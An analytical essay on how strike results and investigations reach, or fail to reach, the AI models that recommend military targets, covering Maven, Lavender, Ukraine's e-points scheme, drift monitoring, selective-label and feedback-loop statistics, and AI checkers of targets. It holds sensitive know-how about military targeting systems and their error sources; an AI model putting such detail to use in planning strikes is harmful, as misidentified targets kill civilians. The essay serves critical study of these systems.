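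The US Air Force uses two separate boards to investigate crashes of its own aircraft. A safety board can promise witnesses that the service won't use their statements to discipline them, and an accident board gathers evidence for the public and the courts. An army could do the same for strikes that hit the wrong target.

But copying only the promise of confidentiality would be a mistake. Civil aviation also relies on investigators who are independent of the airline, on published reports, and on flight recorders that keep running regardless of the pilot's wishes. The victims are often citizens of the investigating country, with lawyers and a vote. After a strike abroad, the military usually controls the recordings, employs the investigator and decides what to release, while the victims' families may not know whom to ask. Under those conditions, a no-blame rule could easily become a way to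 keep the findings from the public. The Kabul investigation had much of the leniency of an air accident investigation, but no published report. After the Kunduz strike, the military punished personnel and also published the investigation file, which shows that it can do both.

Punishment may also fall on the wrong people. Devitt (2022) expects operators to take the blame for incidents involving AI, while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability. The operators may have had too little information or time to do anything but comply. If the army only dismisses the analyst, the next analyst will receive the same picture and the same four-year-old entry.

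Hathaway argues in her article with Khan that more criminal liability for individuals will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems. She would put more weight on the duty of states to correct systems that keep producing such errors. Khan, as a journalist, did not contribute to this part of the article. Someone who fired recklessly or deleted the log could still be held responsible. The state's duty would also give an investigator a reason to continue after clearing the analyst, because the state would still have to answer for the entry on the depot across the road.

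## How results reach the models that recommend targets

An investigator may trace the warehouse strike to a four-year-old database entry and to a detection model that confuses army trucks with civilian ones. The software will keep recommending tyre warehouses until somebody changes the model, its settings or the information it reads. An army can make such changes in several ways, none of which requires it to know what any of its strikes hit. It can retrain the model on corrected pictures, train it on analysts' clicks, change the score at which it nominates a target, edit the database, or rewrite the instructions for a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

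### Five ways to change a recommendation

**Retraining** starts with labels, the answers that people attach to examples. A worker draws a box around a vehicle in a drone picture and marks it "military truck". Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. A common measure of misfit is:

penalty = −ln(score the model gave to the labelled answer)

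The model in the warehouse example gave "military truck" a score of 0.86 and "haulage lorry" 0.11. If the picture is labelled "military truck", the penalty is 0.15 and training barely changes the model. If someone who has visited the haulage firm relabels it, the penalty rises to 2.21 and training pushes the model away from its old answer. But in a set of 10,000 pictures with an average penalty of 0.15, that correction adds only about 0.14% to the total penalty. One investigated strike will barely affect a model, so engineers would need pictures of hundreds of other haulage yards.

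The label usually comes from a person looking at the same picture as the model, not from anyone on the ground. That person can establish that an object is a truck but may not be able to see who owns it.

**Analysts' clicks** take less work to collect, because analysts have to accept or reject each recommendation anyway. The label is whether the analyst agreed with the model. A rejection is a sound correction when the model has put a box around a boulder, but when the image doesn't show clearly what the object is, an acceptance may only repeat the model's guess. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, relays one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An engineer who trained a model on those clicks couldn't tell which ones had involved any thought.

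**Moving the threshold** does not change the model's weights or require labels. In Wolf's invented example, a strict rule is wrong about one in 100 of the people it flags but misses half of the real targets. A looser rule finds more targets but also flags more civilians. Strike outcomes could help a commander choose between the rules, but a commander could also loosen the rule only because the target list was running short.

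**Editing the database** is the most direct way for an inquiry's findings to change a recommendation. Once a clerk changes an entry's category label from "rocket store" to "tyre dealer", the software stops counting the entry as evidence the next time it runs, with no retraining. The correction can come from a strike's outcome, but it could equally have come from a business directory before the strike.

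**New instructions** can make a language model state the date of its newest evidence about a building. Engineers normally have no label to compare the answers with, so they read some of them and judge for themselves whether they have improved. Engineers can also tell the model to check its answer before giving it, as Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). In the warehouse case, the model would be checking its answer against the same old entry it had already used. Manson was told that such errors can be contained rather well, but she said in an NPR interview (Burnett and Kelly, 2026) that this needs continual testing.

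### Frozen models and models that learn in use

A frozen model has fixed weights, so a frozen image model will give the same picture the same score even after an investigator proves that the score was misleading. For a periodically updated model, engineers train a new version away from the battlefield, test it and release it. The weights of a model that learns during use change as clicks or results come in.

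Militaries restrict learning during use mainly because they can't test a model that keeps changing. Testers who evaluate a model on Monday may learn little about how it will behave on Friday. The U.S. Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that frequent changes to a system already make it hard to generalise from particular tests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing when machine learning changes how a system operates, but it doesn't currently cover decision-support systems.

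An enemy could also use decoys to mislead a model that learns from strikes. If the army bombs a wooden rocket launcher and records a hit, the model will learn to classify wooden launchers as real. It is also easier to keep old versions for investigators if the model is updated four times a year rather than every minute.

A frozen model keeps its faults until its developers update it. Maven's developers have worked in 90-day cycles, while the US campaign in Iran lasted 38 days. Without an emergency update, a fault present on the first day could have lasted throughout the campaign.

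### How Maven learns

Maven's engineers had plenty of video, but little of it was labelled. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Shabibi reports that engineers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* puts the training set at 4 million or more images of military objects, all labelled by people.

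The early models worked badly in the field. They processed each video frame separately, so detections flickered on and off, and they labelled clouds as flying school buses. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the software. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes how the project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to join the operators. Together they adjusted how detections appeared on screen, for example whether to mark them with a box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. Much of this early learning concerned the display and how analysts used it.

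Maven's engineers have also changed the models themselves in response to failures. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or to Russian tanks. According to Bateman and Manson, US staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The feedback loop was fast and effective, but the images were unusually easy to label because nobody doubted whose tanks they were.

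*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps routinely updated its algorithms in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to fit regular military exercises. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, which keeps their errors out of the next decision but doesn't correct the model.

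In the exercises, units fire at practice targets and the organisers know what every object on the range is, so engineers can check whether each detection was correct, which is rarely possible in war. But the exercises are unlikely to include cases such as a tyre dealer whose intelligence file is misleading.

The corps' commander judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. With about 20 people, its targeting cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. A team can become that efficient without identifying targets more accurately. The Maven Smart System can also store battle damage assessments, which puts a recommendation and its result on the same platform. Probasco doesn't describe anyone training a model on these assessments. They would make poor labels for identification because they repeat the identity already recorded in the target's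 folder.

### Maven's accuracy, from Somalia to Ukraine

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the earliest figure, which comes from a report made a week after the first combat trials. Later accounts give very different numbers.

| Setting | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, December 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types | Trajectory Magazine |
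| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Desert such as western Iraq, in changing weather | Can fall below 30% | Airwars |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The figures for 2017 and Somalia look contradictory but could describe the same model. For example, if footage contains 100 vehicles and the model puts boxes around 80 of them and around 100 rocks, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its boxes are wrong. None of the published accounts defines "accuracy" or "success" clearly enough to show which measure it used.

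The models did worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan because they had worked with images of people on dusty yellow ground and now had to find them against green jungle. An army that moves a model to a new country therefore can't rely on the model's old score.

A model that makes ten false detections per square kilometre would draw 1,000 false boxes over 100 square kilometres of front. If that area held 50 real vehicles, fewer than 5% of the model's boxes would be right, even if it found every vehicle. Analysts can dismiss most of the false boxes at a glance, and their rejections would make useful training data, but the danger comes from the few that look right.

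The figures for Ukraine and the desert are the newest public ones. They come from accounts published in 2026, but neither figure has a precise date. They can't show a trend because they measure different things in different places. The Pentagon has published no accuracy figure for the models it used against Iran.

### Watching for drift

A frozen model can become less accurate as the world changes, a problem known as drift. In February 2024, the US Air Force asked companies for tools to manage it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force provides more details about plans for 'battle management' of AI* describes the plan, in which an "AI Interface Officer" would watch the performance of models on drones. If bad weather made an object detector unreliable, a safety officer would judge the risk to the mission, and specialists working remotely could retrain or replace the model, perhaps while the drone was in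 the air.

The Air Force called drift detection research "still in its infancy" and asked companies to integrate existing methods, even rudimentary ones. One simple method compares new pictures with the training pictures and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It would detect snow, but it would miss a rocket store's conversion into a tyre warehouse because the roof would look the same.

The plan also suggests an alarm for when too many drones are shot down or missions go badly. The warehouse strike would not set it off, because the aircraft came home and the bomb hit its aim point. The Air Force would have to add confirmed identification errors to the alarm's triggers for it to respond to misidentification.

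### Lavender's sample and its threshold

Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by Yuval Abraham, who relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

According to the article, the military trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the system then looked for people with similar traits. Those traits reportedly included changing phones or addresses often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Wolf calls such traits proxies, because none of them makes a person a lawful target. One of Abraham's sources said the training data also included civil defence workers, under a loose definition of "operative".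 If so, training on more of the same data would only have made the model better at finding civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had identified 90% correctly. The army then approved its wide use. A random sample is a better method than anything publicly described for Maven. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error would put the true figure between about 86% and 93%. But the checkers reportedly compared Lavender's output with other intelligence rather than with what strikes had revealed. If a militant had passed his old phone to a cousin, and both the model and the checker relied on records of that phone, both could make the same mistake.

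The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold in use at the time of the check. Abraham's sources said that the threshold changed, and that on days with too few targets the army attacked people with lower scores. In a hypothetical case, the software lists 1,000 men with scores above 90, and 900 of them belong to an armed group. The army then lowers the threshold to 80, which adds another 1,000 men, half of them members. The list is now 70% right, so quoting 90% from the original check would overstate its accuracy.

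Human review could have revealed such a decline, but officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each junior target and checked only that the person was male. They assumed that a woman on the list was an error because they knew of no female operatives. A model trained on these rejections would learn only that women are not targets. The military says analysts must examine every target independently. If they do, their rejections could provide valuable labels.

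A lecture that The Guardian reported in April 2024 offers some evidence that Israeli developers have used such labels. In the 2023 lecture, a colonel who led an AI unit in Israeli intelligence said his team had started from known members of a group, ranked other people by their similarity to those members and set a threshold. He said intelligence officers' feedback then helped improve the algorithm. If his description is accurate, the model learned from what officers believed about the candidates.

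Strike outcomes could have tested those beliefs, but three of Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army skipped damage assessment for junior targets marked with the help of AI. Previously, the army checked after a strike whether the target had died and who had died with him. The army had accepted that about one recommendation in ten would be wrong, and these checks might have shown which ones.

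### Points for hits in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone crews have a direct incentive to document results. Under a government scheme called e-points, crews upload video of their hits, specialists in Kyiv check it, and units spend the points they earn on drones and other equipment. In July 2025, the BBC reported that a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. In November 2025, the Guardian reported that the reward for killing a Russian soldier had doubled from 6 points to 12. Units earned far more points for capturing a soldier.

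The scheme is based on actual outcomes, and a video of a burning tank is good evidence that the crew hit a tank. But the scheme mainly changes what crews look for and which drones they buy, and doesn't by itself change the weights of any model. It can also distort behaviour, as one soldier told the BBC about units that attacked vehicles already out of action to earn points.

Crews earn nothing for uploading video of a miss or a strike on a civilian car, or for leaving a doubtful target alone. If a model were trained only on videos that earned rewards, its training examples would include thousands of correct hits and hardly any mistakes. They would also not show what a crew saw just before correctly deciding not to attack.

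Ukraine's wider collections of combat footage are more promising because continuous video includes misses and uneventful flights as well as hits. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a system called OCHI had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. In March 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry offered its allies access to battlefield data for training AI, including millions of annotated images. The offer doesn't show how often anyone checked the annotations on the ground, so a "soldier" label may only mean that someone viewing the image thought it showed a soldier.

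Some of the evidence also had to pass between two armies. In 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find potential targets for Ukraine and, according to Kraus, sent 267 on its busiest day. Ukrainian forces decided what to hit and sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection. The published accounts describe this exchange in some detail but don't explain how reports of wrong targets got back to the people training the models.

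### What suppliers can see

A company that runs a public chatbot can usually see users' ratings and complaints, but it sees much less once its model is on a classified military network. In her conversation with Hendrix, Manson says no supplier has access to the full use of its tools in a classified setting. Companies therefore depend on the military to be a good custodian. Anthropic's language model Claude supported operations against Iran, and Manson considers it an open question how much of the military's use of Claude the company could see.

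A supplier can't trace an error to its model without the prompt, the model's answer and the result of the strike. It can run tests on invented cases, but these may not include a warehouse with an outdated entry and a misleading truck detection. The military could send the supplier a declassified version of a real case if someone had recognised the error and kept the record.

Suppliers with staff beside the users are better placed to learn about errors. Probasco's team watched field engineers at exercises train soldiers and collect complaints, and interviewed Palantir engineers who had deployed abroad with the corps. But soldiers can only report the errors they know about. They will notice a slow map or a box around a rock, but may never learn that a building was wrongly identified. The programme also hired a separate company, MORSE, to set up continuous testing, and sometimes gave several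 suppliers the same task, which lets the government compare their models on the same pictures.

In principle, the government can see the whole chain. Supporters of Maven told Manson that the platform tags every piece of data so that people can trace it later. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One, which should leave fewer places to search. If the tagging works as Maven's supporters describe, Central Command should be able to tell whether the platform contributed to a strike made today. It said it couldn't do this for the strikes of February 2024.

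Changing suppliers can also erase what a model has learned. After Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019, another company maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. The army keeps its corrected database entries whichever company supplies the model, but instructions that staff refined for Claude may not work as well with another company's language model.

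### From confirmed harm to a changed model

There is no public evidence that a confirmed case of civilian harm has led anyone to retrain a targeting model, move its threshold or change its instructions. This is true of the US, Israeli and Ukrainian systems. Such changes may have been made in secret, although US soldiers have disclosed other improvements, telling researchers how they had improved Maven after bad weather.

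The closest published example involves a near miss. Just before a US drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had been visible for 40 seconds. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The test was a sensible use of a real incident and suggests that the software could help prevent civilian deaths. But it used an existing model, and the account mentions no change to that model. Detecting a person quickly also doesn't show that the model could tell a shepherd from a fighter.

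In the US system, information about results gets lost before it reaches an engineer. Reviewers of casualty reports haven't examined the targeting technology, so their files don't identify a model to correct. Sometimes the raw data is lost through routine practice. When Maven's team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy supplied the data after some resistance. Providing pictures of every target later found to be civilian would be technically similar, though an army might be more reluctant to do it.

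### A simulation of human and machine learning together

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates how an operator and an AI system might learn from each other during an operation. Together they judge proportionality, the legal test that weighs expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. In the invented scenario, planners have an hour to assess a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospitals' data links.

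The model tracks six quantities, including the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, trust and the authority that the operator delegates to the AI. The AI's competence changes according to this equation:

change in competence = α × feedback from the operator − β × uncertainty in the environment

The coefficients α and β set the strength of each effect. Feedback always enters with a plus sign, so more of it can only help in the model, even when it is wrong. For example, the AI would become more competent if an operator confidently labelled a tyre warehouse as a rocket store. Maathuis and Cools set the quality of the operator's labels at 0.65 and of the AI's explanations at 0.75, but they didn't measure either value in real teams.

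Delegated authority rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The last two terms cancel, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. Later in the simulation, trust collapses and the AI loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools treat as grounds to delay, replan or abandon the attack. They don't give the coefficients that govern trust and awareness, so a reader can't check how much of the collapse is due to the values they chose.

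The score also depends on the assumption that military advantage comes partly from the AI's authority, so the attack becomes less valuable in the model when the operator takes back control. In reality, disabling an air-defence network gives the same advantage whoever made the decision.

Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it behaves as doctrine would lead them to expect, for example by withdrawing authority under uncertainty. The model is useful for exploring a theory, but it can't show whether feedback improves real judgements. The simulated hour ends before any attack, so no result comes back to correct the operator or the AI. Maathuis and Cools also cite an experiment with people and a rescue robot, in which structured joint learning improved people's understanding of their partner but not necessarily the team's performance. A stronger test for targeting would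 give some teams wrong corrections, such as a tyre warehouse labelled as a confirmed rocket store, and measure how many teams noticed.

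## Why strike results make unreliable training data

If an army gave the engineers who train its targeting model every strike log, every damage report and the verdict on every casualty report, they would have thousands of labelled examples. Many of the labels would be wrong, and most of the wrong labels would make the model look better than it is.

### Six errors on file

Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets in a hypothetical campaign and misidentifies 100 of them. One error in five leads to a report that reaches the army, so it receives 20 reports. It judges 30% of them credible, which is more than the one in six that the US military accepted in Khan's files. The army therefore records six errors, an apparent error rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 10%.

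Engineers who retrain the model on these records give it 994 successes, 94 of them false, and six errors. Training with the penalty described earlier pushes a model's scores towards the frequencies in its labels, so its scores for targets like these would move towards 0.994, when the correct score is 0.90. The new scores would fit the records better than the old ones, so the engineers could sincerely report an improvement.

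The arithmetic for undoing the damage is simple:

true errors = recorded errors ÷ chance that an error gets recorded = 6 ÷ (0.20 × 0.30) = 6 ÷ 0.06 = 100

But a real army doesn't know that the chance of an error being recorded is 0.06, because its counts of reports received and accepted leave out the errors nobody reported. If the chance were 0.03, six recorded errors would mean 200 real ones, and if it were 0.12, they would mean 50. The army's files would look the same in all three cases. To estimate the chance, the army needs to audit a random sample of strikes in full, whether or not anyone complained, and check how many of the errors it finds were already on file. Statisticians sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two lists, but the basic method requires lists compiled independently, and many of the cases on the military's list come from Airwars.

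The small number of recorded errors adds to the uncertainty. Even if each error had exactly a 0.06 chance of being recorded, 100 errors would usually produce between 2 and 11 records. Dividing those counts by 0.06 to estimate the total would give between 33 and 183 errors.

The chance of being recorded also varies from case to case. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives a medical example: whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how much money they have and how bad their symptoms are. Suppose 50 of the army's errors happen in cities, where one in ten is recorded, and 50 in villages, where one in 50 is. The file holds five city errors and one village error, so a model trained on it would learn that cities are five times as risky as villages. If a new version of the model still made 100 errors, but all in villages, recorded errors would fall from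 six to two.

### Outcomes only for the targets an army strikes

The selective labels problem arises when outcomes are seen only for cases someone chose to act on. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate it with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A judge has to release a defendant before the court can find out whether they would skip the hearing. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges picked them for seeming likely to return. D'Amour writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

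Suppose the software recommends 2,000 buildings, commanders strike 1,000, and investigators establish that exactly 100 of those strikes were wrong. If nobody checks the other 1,000 buildings, the software's error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all of them were real targets, to 55%, if none were. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the worst outcomes a model might produce, and ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each removes for its cost. An army with few investigators could use such a ranking, but would have to redo it whenever engineers changed the model or the threshold.

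Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Applied to targeting, it would start with a permissive commander who approves 90 of 100 recommendations and a strict one who approves 50. Analysts take the permissive commander's 90 strikes and remove the 40 that a new model rates as most doubtful. They then compare the error rate in the remaining 50 with the strict commander's. If the model's 50 contain fewer errors, it is better at spotting doubtful targets than the strict commander. The comparison is fair only if both commanders receive similar cases, which is unlikely if one covers a city and the other a desert. The method also requires knowing which of the 90 strikes were wrong.

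The problem is worse when the log omits information that influenced the decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers, such as judges, who see information missing from the recorded data. A legal adviser might reject a warehouse because a colleague mentioned on the phone that families were sheltering there. In the log, that warehouse looks just like one the commander approved, so engineers who assume the two are alike will underestimate the risk of striking the rejected one.

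Some kinds of case never enter the data. The usual corrections give extra weight to rare cases, which works only if every kind of case has some chance of appearing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is seldom reasonable, because people always decide the easy cases the same way. No commander knowingly approves a strike on a working hospital, so there are no strike results to reweight for buildings that everyone recognised as hospitals.

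Some outcomes missing from targeting data could still be found, unlike those missing from bail data. A jailed defendant has no chance to skip the hearing, so there is no outcome to find. A warehouse contains either tyres or rocket parts whether or not anyone bombs it, and it is easier to inspect if it is still standing. An army that gained access to the buildings could therefore check many of the recommendations it rejected.

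### Checks that depend on who complains

Even among the strikes that took place, only some outcomes are checked, and those are not chosen at random. Medical statisticians have studied this problem, called partial verification, for decades, because doctors send most patients who test positive for a biopsy but few who test negative. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

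Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, apply it to an old trial of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Of 900 patients, only 88 had a biopsy. The correction takes the cancer rate among the patients who had a biopsy and applies it to everyone with the same test result:

| Test result | All patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in all patients |
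|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67 | 37 | 26 | 47 |
| Negative | 833 | 51 | 7 | 114 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test caught 26 of 33 cancers, or 79%. After the correction, the estimate fell to about 47 of 161, or 29%, so the test probably missed most cancers.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the seven cancers in the second row, each of which stands for about 16 patients. Arifin and Yusof give a range of 13% to 45% for it. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* reaches the conclusion in its title. An army that tried to estimate its total errors from six recorded ones would have a similar problem.

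It would also break the method's main assumption, that the chance of a case being checked depends only on its test result. After a strike, that chance depends on whether the target was really military, because relatives report the deaths of warehouse workers but nobody files a complaint when a rocket store is destroyed. In the invented campaign, reviewers looked at 20 strikes and accepted that six (30%) were wrong. Applying that rate to all 1,000 strikes gives 300 errors, three times the true number, while counting every unreviewed strike as correct gives only six.

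Health researchers face the same choice about what to do with unchecked cases. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI screening for tuberculosis, cites a survey in Lesotho in which the estimated share of people with the disease ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysts accounted for people whose status nobody had verified.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that appear fine. In the heart screening described in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child with a positive result had a full scan, and so did a random sample of those with negative results. Medicine often omits this step too. Only seven of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked women with negative results to a cancer registry to see who later fell ill. An army has no such registry, so it would have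 to collect equivalent data by investigating strikes that nobody complained about.

### Looking where the last strikes succeeded

Past results also influence where an army looks next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied the same problem in software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017). They model it as an urn with red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where the police go, then puts it back. If the police discover a crime, another ball of that colour goes in, so police are more likely to return to that district.

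If the police discover a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually spend all their time in the second, which makes it look from the records as if all the crime happens there. Even with identical rates, the police settle on a random split rather than an equal one, and it depends on the balls in the urn at the start.

Reports from residents help because they come from both districts regardless of where the police are. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the visits. With only police discoveries in the data, it received all of them. If residents' reports have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives about 60%. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, which the researchers doubt.

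They also propose a correction. If the police visit one of two districts nine days in ten and the other one day in ten, analysts discard nine-tenths of the crimes discovered in the first and one-tenth of those discovered in the second. In their simulations, this moved the estimates towards the true rates.

An army could make a similar mistake with drones. If it flies nine-tenths of its missions over one valley, and nine-tenths of the enemy rocket stores it finds are there, it should not conclude that the valley has more of them than other areas. To correct for where it searched, it needs a record of every flight, including those that found nothing. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that sensor availability and deception can skew data.

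But the repair assumes that every discovered crime was a real one. In a valley with 30 haulage yards and no rocket stores, strikes on the yards would still be recorded as "destroyed rocket stores", and those records would attract more drones. Reweighting would give the army an accurate rate of recorded hits, but that rate is of little use if the sites hit were civilian businesses.

### Predictions that change what they predict

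A prediction about people often affects what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a theory of such effects that Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. When a video site predicts that a video will be popular, it displays the video prominently, which helps make it popular. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there, and they fill the road.

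Their account of retraining is the part that matters most for targeting. If D(θ) stands for the data that appear while model θ is in use, each round of retraining chooses

θ(next) = the model with the lowest average error on D(θ(current))

If the data respond only weakly to changes in the model, and the measure of error meets some technical conditions, repeated retraining settles on one stable model. No other model does better on the data this one generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the data give no reason to replace it, even though a different model might have done better if it had been used instead.

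Suppose a model flags warehouses with trucks in the yard. The army strikes them and records each as a rocket store, so the next training set shows trucks outside nearly every rocket store. A barn that held rockets but had no trucks outside is missing from the data because the model didn't flag it. Engineers could retrain the model repeatedly on such data without changing it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the distortion that an earlier model leaves in the training data "performative bias".

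A model can also do harm while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

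In an example with invented numbers, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months when everyone gets treatment. Without treatment, only 30% of patients with fast tumours survive that long. If the hospital follows the model and withdraws treatment from the patients with fast tumours, whom treatment helped most, the survival gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 40. As a result, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

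A model may also look less accurate because it works, as when it identifies patients at high risk and doctors then save them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after a hospital adopts it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is always possible in settings where predictions affect outcomes, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

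The parallel with targeting is limited because a strike doesn't change what a building was used for. It does change the evidence and how people behave. For example, a model might treat frequent changes of address as a sign of membership in an armed group, one of the traits Lavender reportedly used. If half of the fighters and 1% of the other residents move often in a town with 1,000 fighters and 99,000 others, the model flags 500 fighters and 990 others, so about a third of the people flagged are fighters. If strikes then drive families from their homes and 10% of the others move often, only about one flagged person in 20 is a fighter, partly because of strikes that the model recommended.

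A prediction is even harder to score when the army acts to prevent the attack. If the software predicts that rockets will be launched from a farm tonight and the army bombs the farm, no rockets are launched, whether or not the prediction was correct.

### Labels that assume the dead were fighters

After a deadly strike, someone has to record who was killed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. The administration said in 2016 that it did not automatically treat such men as combatants. There is no public evidence of whether such labels have been used to train a targeting model, but a model trained on them would learn from any civilian mislabeled this way as if he had been a combatant.

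Suppose strikes kill 200 men, of whom 120 were fighters. The army records all of them as fighters except five whose families produced convincing papers. Engineers then test two new models against these records. One labels every man a fighter and scores 97.5%. The other labels all 200 men correctly but matches the records on only 125 of them, so it scores 62.5% and the engineers would choose the first.

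The closest studied parallel comes from intensive care. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have woken up, mostly because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment or another condition had intervened. Researchers have often counted such patients as bad outcomes, but a model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors withdrew or limited treatment in the past. Similarly, if an army presumes that the people it kills are fighters and labels them that way, a model trained on those labels would learn whom the army has killed in the past.

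Shen and colleagues instead kept patients with known outcomes apart from uncertain patients, and used estimates from three to five experts for each uncertain patient. Two of their models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 out of 1. For the uncertain patients, one model's estimates differed from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average and the other's by five. The model closer to the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes. In targeting, a test restricted to people with confirmed identities could therefore miss a large disagreement about everyone else.

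Experts' estimates are opinions, and an army's experts may have read the same intelligence file that led to the strike. More records of the same kind don't help either. If 95% of the dead men in one district are listed as fighters and 60% in another, the actual share of fighters may differ, or the clerks may classify the dead differently. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data alone can't reveal biased labels.

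It is easier to establish whether a dead man belonged to the armed group than whether a patient would have recovered. His membership is a matter of fact, and relatives, employers or the group's captured pay lists may settle it. Until they do, "unknown" would be a better label than "fighter".

### AI that checks AI

Militaries could try to catch errors with a second system. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes using AI to vet targets and to assess damage after strikes. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines several sources to assess whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target.

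How much such a checker helps depends on where it gets its information. Of 100 wrong recommendations, let 50 come from a stale database record that the checker also reads. It sees "rocket store" in the same entry and agrees with all 50. It catches 80% of the other 50, which is 40, so 60 errors remain. A checker with independent data that catches 80% of all the errors leaves 20. In general:

errors left = shared errors + (1 − catch rate) × other errors

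With the shared record, 50 errors would remain even if the checker caught all the others. Adding a second checker that reads the same database would reduce the total only from 60 to 52. If the two checkers were independent and tended to miss different errors, adding the second would reduce the total from 20 to four.

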